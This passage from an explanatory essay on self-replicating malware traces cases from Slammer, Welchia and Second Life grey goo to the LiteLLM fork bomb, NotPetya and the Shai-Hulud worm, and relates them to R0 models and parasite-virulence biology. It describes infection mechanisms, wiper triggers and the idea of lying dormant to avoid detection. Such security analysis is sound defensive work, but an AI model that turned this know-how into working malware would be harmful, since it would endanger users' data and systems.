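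The shortage shows in the traffic figures. If 75,000 hosts had each kept up the early average of 4,000 packets a second, they would have sent 300 million a second. The measured peak was a little over 55 million, less than a fifth of that. Copies at the same site had to share its internet connection. A one-megabit link can carry about 280 of the worm's packets a second, and one infected machine could fill it. Ten infected machines behind that link could have sent out no more packets than one, so the other nine would have added nothing to the worm's spread beyond the site.

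Slammer had no payload, so the damage came from its traffic. Many sites lost their internet connections, and some routers and switches crashed, probably because they ran out of processor time or memory. The outages led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. Most of the internet's main carriers stayed stable.

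Exhaustion can therefore limit a replicator before it destroys anything, but this gave Slammer's hosts little protection, because the worm still reached nearly all of them. If it had carried destructive code, congestion between sites would not have stopped that code from running on machines already infected. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm* (2004) describes a worm released the year after Slammer that did carry such code.

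The limit also depended on every copy sending packets at full speed. A slower worm might never have filled the links. Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm could stop searching once it had infected every vulnerable machine and then lie dormant. They thought that if Slammer had stopped sending packets after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found.

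Within an hour, many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's packets. This relieved the network but came too late to affect the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every host it could. The blocking was easy because few important services used the same port, the number that tells a computer which program a packet is for. If the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

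### Welchia, a worm meant to repair machines

In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading through another flaw in Windows, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, that entered through the same flaw. According to InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer.

The worm also sent large numbers of pings, short messages used to check whether a machine is present at an address. On August 19, *Urgent* (Pearson, 2003), a notice to university security staff, relayed reports of serious network slowdowns and said that some universities were temporarily blocking all pings. A reply, *Re* (Rowe, 2003), reported that the traffic stopped practically everything else on the network at Oakland University in Michigan, although a power cut had also contributed to the problems there.

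The US Navy gained almost nothing from Welchia's repair, and the worm disrupted its internal network. The network had escaped Blaster, and when Welchia arrived, staff were about to install Microsoft's patch after weeks of testing it for faults. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web services on 50,000 computers almost stopped. A Navy captain, quoted in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), called it "an unintentional denial-of-service attack".

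Welchia was supposed to clean up after Blaster, but a manager at the security company Symantec told InternetNews that at other organisations it was preventing administrators from doing so. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who had analysed Slammer, saw a report that three-quarters of the Navy network had been unusable. He wrote to a security mailing list that this should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms (Weaver, 2003).

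Welchia's author evidently intended it to copy itself and repair machines, but probably did not intend the outages. The copies caused the harm by searching for more machines, which would have produced the same traffic whatever they did on arrival.

### Self-copying objects in Second Life

Copies can also exhaust a service that many people share, even if they never leave its servers. In Second Life, a virtual world run by Linden Lab, users build objects and add scripts to them. A script can make an object create other objects. To keep the copying going beyond one generation, the object must also give the new objects a copy of the replication script, according to an Escapist article about an attack called GriefSpawn.

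Users called these attacks grey goo, after imaginary machines that turn the world into copies of themselves. During an attack in October 2006, Linden Lab closed Second Life to new logins and restarted its regions in turn, according to a company log that Boing Boing (2006) reproduced. On November 19, spinning golden rings from the Sonic the Hedgehog games filled Second Life. SC Magazine's *Grey goo attack briefly fells Second Life* reported that the rings replicated whenever a player picked one up.

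The rings overloaded the central database. The Register's *Second life plagued by 'grey goo' attack* (2006) listed effects including unreliable account balances, vanishing clothes and the loss of teleportation, the usual way of getting around. Linden Lab detected the rings within 15 minutes and removed them, but service took about two hours to return more or less to normal.

Linden Lab had added a restriction after GriefSpawn, and by May 2006, six months before the rings appeared, it had a limit called the grey goo fence. Staff and users discussed it in a forum thread, *Grey Goo Fence* (Chung, 2006). One user gave the limit as 240 new objects in six seconds, or 40 a second. As users understood it, all the descendants of one object counted towards the same total, and once they exceeded the limit, their attempts to create more objects failed.

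Even when limited to 40 new objects a second, a family of objects could still produce 36,000 in the 15 minutes that Linden Lab took to detect the rings. Without a limit, if each object made a copy every ten seconds, the family would pass 36,000 in under three minutes and keep doubling. Chung saw the fence as a way to slow an attack enough for staff to deal with it by hand.

One user pointed out that an object could get around the fence by moving into the next region, where it would start again with a fresh allowance. After an attack in September 2006, Linden Lab developed a way to block self-replicating objects from crossing between regions.

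Linden Lab also tightened the fence, which then began blocking harmless objects. It repeatedly blocked an object that one teacher used to hand out material to a class of fewer than ten people. Another user could no longer grow her artificial plants. A Linden Lab programmer admitted one of the new checks was a bad idea and removed it from the next version. He planned to target the fence more narrowly at objects that create other objects capable of creating more, and to allow a higher overall rate of object creation.

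The rings appeared less than two months later. The computer scientist Stefan Savage, another researcher who had studied Slammer, said in TechNewsWorld's *Second Life Target of Self-Replicating Worm* that the rings' author had evidently found a hole in the filters.

### The npm package flood

In late 2025, somebody flooded npm, the public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. The packages contained a script that ran in an endless loop. Every seven seconds, it made up a name from Indonesian first names and foods, edited the package's description file, and published the result as a new package. OpenSourceMalware's *IndonesianFoods Worm Publishes 86,000+ Malicious NPM Packages*, written by the researcher who discovered the flood, reports 86,583 packages from 60 accounts and calls the script a worm.

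AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025) reports still more packages, also describes the attack as self-replicating, and explains the motive. A scheme called tea.xyz paid cryptocurrency to programmers whose packages appeared to be widely used. The spammers made their packages depend on one another, so each seemed to have many users. The packages used up the registry's storage and bandwidth, though they stole nothing.

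In *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (2025), Philipp Burckhardt of the security company Socket disputed the word "worm". He pointed out that installing a package did not run the script, which somebody had to start by hand. Even if the script had started during installation, it would have crashed because it needed a file that did not exist in that location. He found no sign that it had run on victims' machines or taken over their accounts, and he traced the packages to about a dozen accounts created to publish them.

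The figures in the original report support Burckhardt. At one package every seven seconds, a single script could publish all 86,583 in about a week, so the flood didn't require copies that made further copies. Nine of the listed accounts had exactly 5,250 packages each, and one script could publish that many in just over ten hours. Identical totals would be surprising if the script had spread from one programmer's machine to another's.

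Every package that contained the script could be used to make more packages, but nobody has shown that any copy ran except where the spammers ran it. On that evidence, a few people mass-produced the packages rather than releasing a program that spread by itself. Snyk, another security company, reached much the same view in *Automated Package-Publication Incident IndonesianFoods in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025), noting that the script had no automatic stopping condition and that people seemed to have started it on particular days.

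The number of packages is also in dispute. Snyk estimated 4,000 to 5,000 and attributed the higher figures to counting several versions of the same package. Amazon's count is better supported, because its team submitted the packages to a public database, which gave each one its own identifier. Burckhardt reported that npm had removed up to 150,000.

### The LiteLLM fork bomb

On March 24, 2026, attackers published a compromised version of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use AI models from many companies. Their code was meant to steal passwords and keys, but it also contained an accidental fork bomb, which led to its discovery.

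FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is a first-hand account of a fork bomb that the company found on one of its own machines. The attackers had placed their launcher in a type of file that Python processes every time it starts. The launcher started a second Python process to run the stealing code. As that process started, it read the same file and launched another, which did the same. FutureSearch described the growth as exponential and called the fork bomb a bug in the malware. As with Ruth Lewart's teaching program, the copies multiplied because a start-up rule interacted with code written for another purpose.

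The FutureSearch engineer, Callum McMahon, had been testing a code editor add-on that installed LiteLLM without his asking. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, his machine ran out of memory and stopped responding shortly after Python started. He traced the problem to LiteLLM. The security company Trend Micro reported similar failures on production systems, where processors ran at full load and the operating system killed software that had run out of memory.

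Like some early viruses, the malware revealed its presence, in this case by using up the machine's memory. The attackers had good reason to avoid detection, since a program that steals passwords works best if its host keeps running normally. Removing the processes would free the memory, but the attackers would still have any stolen passwords, so FutureSearch advised users to replace every password and key on an affected machine.

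The attackers had also compromised the previous version, 1.82.7. Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the code in 1.82.7 was in an ordinary program file and ran only when another program loaded it. FutureSearch added 1.82.7 to its warning later that day, after the crash had drawn attention to 1.82.8. The Python package registry deleted both versions about four and a half hours after 1.82.8 appeared. The theft might have gone unnoticed for longer if the launcher had started its second process only once.

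## Copying programs that overwrite storage

The LiteLLM fork bomb filled a machine's memory, which a restart clears. A copy written to a disk can do lasting harm because it replaces whatever was stored there, even if the program has no payload and its author intended no damage. The author has to decide which part of the disk is free, usually by looking at one kind of machine, and the same place on another machine may hold a user's files. ANIMAL checked before every write and the PARC worm had no disk driver, but many authors of early disk viruses took less care.

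### Stoned

Stoned was once among the most widespread computer viruses. The security company F-Secure thinks the virus's author probably meant it to be harmless. It infects the boot sector, the first 512-byte block of a floppy disk, which contains the small program a computer runs when it starts from that disk. Some infected computers occasionally showed a message saying they were stoned.

The virus needs to keep the original boot sector so that the computer can still start normally. It copies the original to another sector and writes itself in the original's place. At the next start, the virus runs first and then runs the original.

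On a floppy disk, Stoned always moves the original to the same address, the third sector on the second side of the outermost track. What that address holds depends on the disk's format. The operating system, DOS, kept its own records at the beginning of every disk. After the boot sector came two copies of a table showing which parts of the disk each file occupied, and then the root directory, which gave each file's name and starting position. One directory sector held 16 entries. The standard DOS layouts show what the virus overwrote:

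| | 360 KB disk | 1.2 MB disk |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors per track on each side | 9 | 15 |
| Sectors before the root directory | 5 | 15 |
| Length of the root directory | 7 sectors (112 entries) | 14 sectors (224 entries) |
| Directory sector at Stoned's chosen address | Seventh and last | Third |
| Entries overwritten | 97 to 112 | 33 to 48 |

The virus damaged a 360 KB disk only if the root directory held more than 96 files, which F-Secure considers rather unlikely. On a 1.2 MB disk, 33 files were enough.

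The contents of the lost files stayed on the disk, but the DOS directory entries that recorded their names and where they began were gone. Removing the virus did not restore the entries. An owner without a backup could only search the disk for the missing contents, and might lose them permanently. The disk itself still worked.

Other programmers produced many variants of Stoned, some of them more careless. Manitoba did not save a floppy disk's original boot sector. Flame moved that sector to track 25 on every kind of disk, and on a floppy that track is well inside the area for files. In October 1995, people found another variant, Angelina, on Seagate hard drives that were still sealed from the factory.

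### Brain's incomplete check

Some viruses looked for free space. Brain, which reached the University of Delaware in October 1987, needed three neighbouring clusters, the units in which DOS allocated disk space. It marked them as faulty so that DOS would not store anything there. Highland (1997) reports in *A History Of Computer Viruses* that Brain left a disk alone if it found no free cluster, but if it found only one, it usually took that cluster and the next two, even if those two belonged to a file.

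Brain infected only 360 KB disks, where a cluster held 1 KB, so a file could lose 2 KB from its middle. The owner then needed another copy of that file. People described Brain as both benign and destructive. Highland explains that it could stay on a disk without doing damage, although some owners of other infected disks lost files. The Lehigh virus was found a month later, and its author made a similar mistake, assuming that part of DOS's command program was safe to overwrite.

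### Jerusalem

In December 1987, staff at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found that a program they had often run had become too large to fit in memory. Every time somebody ran an EXE file, it grew by 1,808 bytes.

The virus responsible, Jerusalem, was supposed to infect each program once. Before infecting a file, it checked whether the last five bytes spelled "MsDos", its marker for an infected program. It wrote this marker into COM files, a simpler type, so they grew only once. According to the analysis Highland published, the virus's author apparently forgot to write the marker into EXE files, so each time one ran, the virus found no marker and added another copy.

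Suppose a program needs 200 KB of memory and the computer has 500 KB available. The program no longer fits after 170 runs, which takes 17 days if people run it ten times a day, and a larger program stops fitting sooner.

This damage was a form of exhaustion, although it changed stored files as overwriting does. The original program was still in the file, but the added copies left too little memory to load it. Removing every copy or reinstalling the program from a clean disk would have made it usable again. *Once upon a time*, an article on the security company Kaspersky's site Securelist, describes another accident. Jerusalem used some of the same system functions as Novell's network software, so infected computers lost their network connections or produced very large print files.

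Jerusalem also had a deliberately destructive payload, which deleted each program the user tried to run on any Friday the 13th from 1988 onwards. The first such date was May 13, 1988. Securelist gives it as November 13, 1987, but the published analysis of the code shows that the virus deleted nothing that year. Yisrael Radai of the university's computing centre reported that all users had received a warning and that, to his knowledge, nobody lost files on May 13. At the university, the coding mistake had exposed the virus months before its payload could run. Elsewhere, users who lost programs on a Friday the 13th had to reinstall them, but this payload did not delete their documents.

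### Dellinger's Apple II viruses

In the early 1980s, Joe Dellinger, a student at Texas A&M University, wrote a virus for the Apple II computer to see how fast it would spread through his own disks. He wanted it to have no noticeable effects and needed three versions to achieve that.

The first version of the virus wrote the Apple's disk operating system, along with a copy of itself, onto the first three tracks of a disk. Apple II History's *Viruses* explains that some people had removed the operating system from their disks to make room for more files. On those disks, the virus damaged the files stored in that space. Dellinger and his friends made the second version disable itself if the operating system was missing, but this version made the operating system 256 bytes too large. A game called Congo still ran on infected machines, but its graphics smeared, presumably because the extra bytes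 occupied memory that the game needed.

In the RISKS Digest, a mailing list about computer hazards, Dellinger later gave two accounts of how people carried the virus out of the experiment on disks. In *An ancient computer virus*, Dellinger (1987) wrote that friends let it escape from a strict quarantine before he had finished perfecting it. His 1991 account, in volume 12, is more detailed and makes the escape sound less like a breach, though he wrote it about nine years after the events. He wrote that the second version of the virus seemed to have no symptoms, so several friends deliberately infected their own disks as part of the test, and one took copies with him to the University of Illinois.

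Users at Illinois kept looking for a good copy of Congo, but each copy they found soon stopped working too. Dellinger's group wrote a program to remove the virus and distributed it there as a cure for the smeared graphics. They worried that the virus would spread faster than the cure, so they also released a third version of the virus to replace the second. It fit into small unused gaps in the operating system, so it needed no extra space.

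The replacement seems to have worked, since Dellinger heard of no more smeared graphics, but this is fairly weak evidence because hardly anyone was looking for viruses at the time. The plan was less risky than Welchia two decades later. Dellinger's viruses spread only when people used or exchanged disks, so a replacement could not flood a network while searching for machines.

The smearing was temporary. An Apple utility called Master Create removed the virus by writing a fresh operating system onto the disk, so owners could keep using their disks and computers. Master Create could not have restored files damaged by the first version, but Dellinger did not think that version ever escaped.

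Around 1985, the third version of Dellinger's virus accidentally protected some disks at Illinois from another virus, which erased disks when computers started from them. Disks that already carried Dellinger's virus only crashed, and Master Create could repair them.

The third version's caution probably also helped it die out. It infected only disks with a completely standard operating system, and such disks became rarer as people switched to improved versions. Dellinger wrote in 1987 that a careful virus took much more work than a careless one. He thought most of the viruses he had heard of did damage because they failed to check what they were overwriting, rather than because their authors were malicious.

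### CIH

Chen Ing-hau, a student in Taiwan, wrote the CIH virus in 1998 for Windows 95 and 98. He gave it a very destructive payload but was careful about where its copies went. Windows program files often contain unused gaps, and CIH split itself among them. An infected file stayed the same length and usually worked normally, so its owner had little reason to suspect anything.

In the best-known version, the payload ran on April 26. It overwrote the beginning of the hard disk, including the records a computer needs to find everything else on the disk. It then tried to overwrite the BIOS, the program that starts a computer before it reads any disk. The BIOS was stored on a chip on the main circuit board, and many computers of the period allowed software to rewrite that chip so that owners could install updates.

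Owners who lost only the disk records could reinstall Windows and restore their files from a backup. Recovery programs could sometimes rebuild the records, because the virus left much of the disk untouched. If the payload had also erased the BIOS, the computer could not start, so it could not reinstall Windows or run a program to repair the BIOS. The chip was normally undamaged, but a technician had to reprogram it in another device or replace it. If the chip was soldered in place, replacing the whole circuit board could be the practical solution.

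For an individual owner, this was close to permanently losing a computer. The wider stock of computers could recover because the attack on the chip worked only on certain hardware, and factories and repair shops could still supply working parts. Recovery depended on other computers surviving, because technicians needed them to reprogram chips and factories needed them to make new ones.

### NotPetya and Maersk's recovery

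On June 27, 2017, attackers released NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine. NotPetya then spread by itself inside company networks, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows that Microsoft had already patched. It encrypted files and the disk's index, and displayed a ransom demand. But the identification code it showed victims was random and unrelated to the encryption key, so paying could not recover the data, and victims without a backup lost it as if it had been overwritten.

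The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Ukraine appeared to be the target, but NotPetya spread to other countries through the internal networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. The destruction was deliberate, but it is not publicly known whether the attackers expected it to reach so many companies outside Ukraine.

NotPetya hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, whose computers depended on about 150 servers called domain controllers. These stored a directory of users, machines and access rights. Each controller regularly copied changes to the others, so if one failed, the rest still had the directory. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, NotPetya wiped every controller it could reach, and Maersk's staff could not find a separate backup of the directory. One controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before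 the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the disk to Britain by way of Nigeria.

Maersk's many copies protected it well against separate failures. If each controller had an independent 1% chance of failing each day, three particular controllers would all fail on the same day only once in a million days. NotPetya removed that independence, because all the controllers were on one network and ran software that it could attack. The copy in Ghana was useful because it was disconnected, and it would have been useful even if Maersk had owned only two controllers.

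Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. NotPetya had not damaged the hardware, so Maersk could rebuild its network once it had the directory. The disruption to the company was temporary, but Maersk permanently lost any files that had no surviving copy.

### The second Shai-Hulud worm

The second Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm on November 24, 2025, destroyed files when it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. It ran when a programmer installed an infected package, unlike the packages in the npm flood. It searched the machine for passwords and for tokens, which give a program access to an online account. It posted the stolen data on GitHub, where programmers store code, and used any npm token it found to add itself to as many as 100 of the victim's packages. Datadog's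 *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week.

Datadog's analysis of the code shows the steps that led to the deletion:

1. The worm looked for a working GitHub token on the machine.
2. If it found none, it searched GitHub for a token that it had already stolen from another victim.
3. If that also failed, it looked for an npm token, which it could use to infect more packages.
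4. If it had no npm token either, it tried to destroy all the files in the user's home directory, where people keep their own work.

Securelist's *Shai Hulud 2.0, now with a wiper flavor* describes the same condition. Being unable to infect more packages was therefore not enough to trigger the deletion. If a machine had a GitHub token but no npm token, the worm could not use it to spread, but it could still send out data from the machine and left the files alone.

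Palo Alto Networks (2025) reports that the worm overwrote files before deleting them, and GitLab (2025) says this made recovery nearly impossible on Unix systems. To get the files back, a victim needed a backup that the worm could not write to. The deletion code targeted the user's own files, so the likely result was permanent data loss on a computer that still worked. Datadog, Securelist and GitLab do not report how many people lost files this way.

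GitLab also warned that efforts to stop the worm could cause more deletion. It said each infected machine continuously checked its access to GitHub and npm, so if the two services cancelled all the stolen tokens at once, thousands of machines might destroy their users' files together. The code GitLab published does not support this. It shows a check that happens while the worm is running, and Datadog and Securelist describe it the same way. Cancelling tokens did pose a smaller danger. At the height of the outbreak, the worm could often use another victim's token. Once GitHub had cancelled those tokens, a machine that then installed an infected package was more likely to reach the deletion step.

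According to a later overview by Palo Alto Networks, a related worm released in May 2026 installed a background program that tested the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds for up to 24 hours. If the victim cancelled the token in that time, the program deleted the home directory. Victims therefore had to remove the program before cancelling the token, although the normal advice is to cancel stolen tokens immediately.

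## Whether a replicator that destroys its hosts can keep spreading

The second Shai-Hulud worm deleted files only where it could neither spread nor send out data, so the deletions hardly slowed it. A program that destroys every host it enters loses machines that could have spread it further, and many people have concluded that such programs limit their own spread. *1986-1987 The Prologue*, an online history of computer viruses, states that a virus cannot survive if it quickly damages its host. HITB's *Witty Extinction* (2004), a security column, describes a widespread belief that a worm must not destroy the machines it needs to spread.

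The belief that a destructive program cannot keep spreading could mean that it will not reach many hosts, or that it will not last long. The evidence for the second claim is much better.

### How much destruction stops an outbreak

The logistic equation assumed that infected hosts stay infected. Suppose instead that they drop out at a rate δ, so that in each hour a fraction δ of them crash or lose the infection when somebody cleans them. The average host then spreads the infection for 1/δ hours. While nearly all other hosts are clean, it infects β new ones an hour, so over its whole infectious life it infects

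R0 = β/δ

The number of infected hosts grows at first if R0 is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Virulence is the part of δ that the replicator itself causes.

In the earlier worked example, β was 0.693 per hour. If the worm also destroyed each host after an average of ten hours, δ would be 0.1 per hour and R0 would be about 6.9. The early doubling time would increase only from 60 minutes to 70. The outbreak would die out from the loss of hosts only if the worm destroyed them in under 87 minutes on average, so that each infected fewer than one other.

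An outbreak with R0 above 1 still ends when the copies run short of clean hosts. Let s be the share of hosts that escape altogether. Over the whole outbreak, the average host is the target of R0(1 − s) successful attacks, and if these fall at random, the chance of receiving none is

s = e^(−R0(1 − s))

The table solves this for 12,000 hosts, assuming that every infected host eventually dies and nobody replaces it.

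| R0 | Share of hosts destroyed | Hosts that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | about 5,000 |
| 2 | 80% | about 2,400 |
| 3 | 94% | about 710 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 84 |
| 10 | 99.995% | fewer than one |

A replicator can therefore kill everything it infects and still reach nearly every host before it dies out.

### The Lehigh virus

The usual example of a virus that destroyed itself comes from Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, where staff found it in November 1987. It infected only COMMAND.COM, the DOS command program, which every start-up disk needed. According to Highland, the virus stayed in memory after somebody started a computer from an infected disk. If the user then listed the files on another disk or ran a program from it, the virus looked for a clean COMMAND.COM there, copied itself into it and added one to a counter. When the counter reached four, the virus overwrote the first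 32 sectors of the disk it had come from, or of the hard disk if the computer had one.

Those 32 sectors held only 16 KB, less than a twentieth of a 360 KB floppy disk. But they included the boot sector, the file tables and the root directory, so the disk became useless. Highland thought that reformatting it and restoring a backup made more sense than trying to recover the data.

Four copies per disk should have been enough for the virus to spread. If each copy had made four more, the virus would have passed 1,000 copies in the fifth generation. On a machine with two floppy drives and no hard disk, a restart set the counter back to zero, so one disk could produce more than four copies. The destruction explains the virus's failure only if most new copies never reached another computer. For example, if one in five copies had started another machine before somebody removed it, R0 would have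 been 0.8.

People at Lehigh were well placed to remove copies early because the computer centre lent program disks to students. Ruined disks came back to the same counter, and the students who worked there noticed how many no longer started. Assistants in the computer laboratory also saw more hard disks crash. When they examined the remaining loan disks, they found that the date on COMMAND.COM was too recent, because the virus had not preserved the original one. They compared the file with a clean copy and isolated the virus. The university then warned its students and staff, and Kenneth van Wyk of Lehigh warned other universities over BITNET.

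The destruction probably did more to stop the virus by alerting people than by using up disks. A virus that ruined disks just as quickly might have lasted longer in a place where people didn't tell each other about the damage.

The virus caused no known large outbreak outside its university, but it is hard to be sure that it never spread elsewhere, which is what the Prologue states. When staff discovered it at the start of a holiday, some students had already gone home with infected disks. Van Wyk thought a student had probably picked it up from a bulletin board, in which case it had existed elsewhere first. A virus catalogue's entry, *Lehigh Virus*, also lists a variant that kept its count in memory, so at some point somebody had a copy to alter.

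### The Witty worm

The Witty worm damaged its hosts' disks from the start and still reached most of the machines it could infect. It appeared on the evening of March 19, 2004, Pacific time, and entered computers through a flaw in Internet Security Systems' firewall products. The flaw had become public the day before. Like SQL Slammer, Witty fit into a single packet and sent copies as fast as it could.

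*The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) reports that an infected machine sent 20,000 packets to random addresses, wrote about 65 KB of data at a random place on its disk, and repeated both steps until it crashed or somebody restarted it. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) analysed packets recorded at unused internet addresses to work out the random numbers that individual copies had used. They found that after each batch of packets the worm picked one of eight possible disk numbers and wrote only if the machine had a disk with that number, so on a machine with one disk, seven in eight attempts wrote nothing.

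There are 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, and some 12,000 of them belonged to machines that the worm could infect. The expected number of new infections from one batch early in the outbreak was therefore

20,000 × 12,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.056

A host needed about 18 batches to infect another host. If every attempt to write had succeeded, it would have overwritten 18 blocks in that time, a little over 1 MB. But a host with one disk would have overwritten only about two. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 infected machines and found an average of 1.7 disks, which gives about four blocks, or 250 KB.

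Random writes are much less dangerous than the Lehigh virus's one well-placed write, although each was four times as large. Consider a one-disk machine with a connection of 10 megabits per second, and suppose that one write in 500 hits something the machine cannot run without. (That last figure is invented.)

| | By the first new infection | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time | about 5 minutes | 12 hours |
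| Batches sent | 18 | about 2,500 |
| Blocks overwritten | about 2 | about 315 |
| Chance that the machine still runs | over 99% | 53% |

These figures assume that every packet arrived. As the outbreak grew, congestion destroyed many packets, and some hosts delivered less than a tenth of what they sent. A one-disk host that lost nine packets in ten would have overwritten about 22 blocks (1.5 MB) for each new infection it caused. Under the same invented assumption, it would have had a 96% chance of still running after overwriting that much.

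The outbreak roughly matched this arithmetic. Shannon and Moore estimate that Witty had infected most of the vulnerable machines when it peaked, after about 45 minutes. Twelve hours after the release, half of the infected hosts were inactive. Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, concluded that the payload did immediate damage but "does not significantly slow the worm's spread".

The measurements put R0 at roughly 60 to 160. Each infected host delivered an average of 357 packets a second, rising to 970 around the peak, which corresponds to between 3.6 and 9.8 new infections an hour while nearly all other hosts were uninfected. Half the hosts were lost in the 11 hours or so after the peak, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.06 per hour. That δ includes losses from network operators filtering the worm's packets and owners patching their machines, so the worm's own virulence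 was lower. Shannon and Moore believed that disk damage was the main reason hosts went quiet, but they did not measure how much each cause contributed.

The timing of the damage mattered far more than the amount. If Witty had destroyed each host after its first batch, R0 would have been 0.056. The worm started on about 110 machines, which Kumar and colleagues think its author had listed in advance. Those machines would have infected six or seven others before the outbreak ended.

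About a tenth of the vulnerable machines escaped for a reason unrelated to the damage. Kumar and colleagues showed that Witty could never generate 10% of all addresses because of a mistake in how it combined random numbers. Other machines escaped for one night because their owners had switched them off. CAIDA (2004), the network research group where Shannon and Moore worked, saw hundreds more vulnerable machines become active on Saturday morning. Enough infected hosts were still running to attack them, and fewer vulnerable machines remained uninfected on each of the next two mornings.

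The Witty worm died out quickly, as people commonly expect of a replicator that destroys its hosts. Its hosts stopped transmitting much sooner than those of earlier worms, and HITB reported that it had effectively disappeared within a few days. By then it had damaged thousands of disks.

### Why selection sometimes favours restraint

Roy Anderson and Robert May argued in *Coevolution of Hosts and Parasites* (1982) that natural selection favours whichever parasite strain has the highest R0, and that this strain need not be mild. Biologists had long expected parasites to become mild over time, reasoning that a parasite that kills its host loses its home. But if a parasite has to multiply inside its host to spread, and multiplying harms the host, then spread and harm rise together. This idea, called the trade-off hypothesis, predicts moderate virulence when each increase in harm brings a smaller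 gain in spread.

An invented example shows why the shape of the trade-off matters. Virulence is α, the rate of spread is β, and infections end for other reasons, such as recovery, at a rate of 0.1 per day. R0 is then β/(α + 0.1). In the second column, β is 2√α, so each increase in virulence adds less to the rate of spread than the last. In the third, β is 5α, so the rate of spread is proportional to virulence.

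| Virulence α (per day) | R0 if gains diminish | R0 if gains keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

If each increase in virulence adds less to transmission than the last, R0 is highest at a virulence of 0.1 and lower for deadlier strains. If transmission keeps pace with virulence, the deadliest strain always has the highest R0.

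Anderson and May's main evidence came from myxoma, a virus that Australian authorities released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, less deadly strains were the most common, though they still killed roughly 70 to 95% of infected rabbits. These strains had the longest time to spread, because rabbits recovered quickly from very mild strains and died quickly from the deadliest ones.

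The argument also depends on conditions that often do not hold:

- The harm must be a cost of spreading. A parasite that does its damage after it has spread, or in an organ that plays no part in spreading, loses nothing by it.
- The host must have to stay alive. Anthrax kills an animal and then spreads from the carcass as long-lasting spores.
- One strain must have the host largely to itself. If several share it, a strain that holds back leaves more for the others.
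- The parasite must be near a steady state. While hosts are plentiful, the fastest-growing strain gets ahead even if its R0 is lower.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose each host with a slow strain infects two others a day and lasts two days, while each host with a fast strain infects six a day and lasts eight hours. R0 is 4 for the slow strain and 2 for the fast one. But after two days of unhindered growth, one infection with the slow strain has become about 20, and one with the fast strain about 400. Anyone counting infections during the outbreak would conclude that destroying hosts quickly helps a strain spread.

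Computer programs mostly do not meet the first condition either. Copying a file or sending a packet need not damage anything, and a payload is separate code that its author can set to run at any time. The CIH virus's payload was set to run on April 26, so it could not affect the virus's spread before then.

### When a disease can destroy its host species

Selection on the parasite is too slow to protect a host species that is already disappearing. Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker reviewed how disease can drive a host species extinct in *Mechanisms of Disease-induced Extinction* (2005). They started from the simplest models, in which a parasite has only one host species and meets new hosts less often as they become rarer. In these models the parasite always dies out before the host does. For example, a disease with an R0 of 5 among 12,000 hosts can no longer grow once fewer than 2,400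 uninfected hosts remain. Infected hosts go on infecting others for a while, which reduces the number of uninfected hosts to about 84, but some always escape infection.

De Castro and Bolker identified several ways this protection fails, including when the host population is small. With an R0 of 10, the equation predicts 0.5 survivors out of 12,000 hosts, too few to found a new population. Even a milder disease can leave so few hosts that chance events kill the rest. The Polynesian tree snail *Partula turgida* seems to have gone extinct this way. Its last known members lived in captivity, and Andrew Cunningham and Peter Daszak (1998) attributed their deaths to a single-celled parasite.

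A parasite can also wipe out a host species if a second host, or a store in the environment, keeps the parasite going. The species' decline then does not slow the parasite, which no longer depends on it. Field studies cited small populations and such reservoirs most often as causes of host extinction. Christmas Island's native rats disappeared within a few years of the arrival of black rats around 1900. Kelly Wyatt and colleagues (2008) found a blood parasite in museum specimens of native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in earlier ones. This is consistent with black rats having brought the disease and survived it, though the specimens are few and cannot prove what killed the native rats.

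The third possibility is that infected hosts keep meeting others just as often when few hosts are left. Sexually transmitted diseases come close to this, because animals look for mates even when mates are scarce. But a worm that guesses addresses at random finds fewer victims as machines crash. A program that reads address lists on its hosts can contact the surviving machines directly, as long as the lists are up to date. Software can also have reservoirs, such as the archive tapes that held copies of ANIMAL.

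### Viruses of bacteria that spread locally

In *Local Migration Promotes Competitive Restraint in a Host–Pathogen "Tragedy of the Commons"* (2006), Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested how a replicator's movement affects its restraint. A tragedy of the commons arises when each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, even though all would do better if everyone took less. In this experiment, the users were T4 viruses and the resource was *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium they infect. T4 has to burst a cell to release its offspring, so it could show restraint only by using up the bacteria more slowly.

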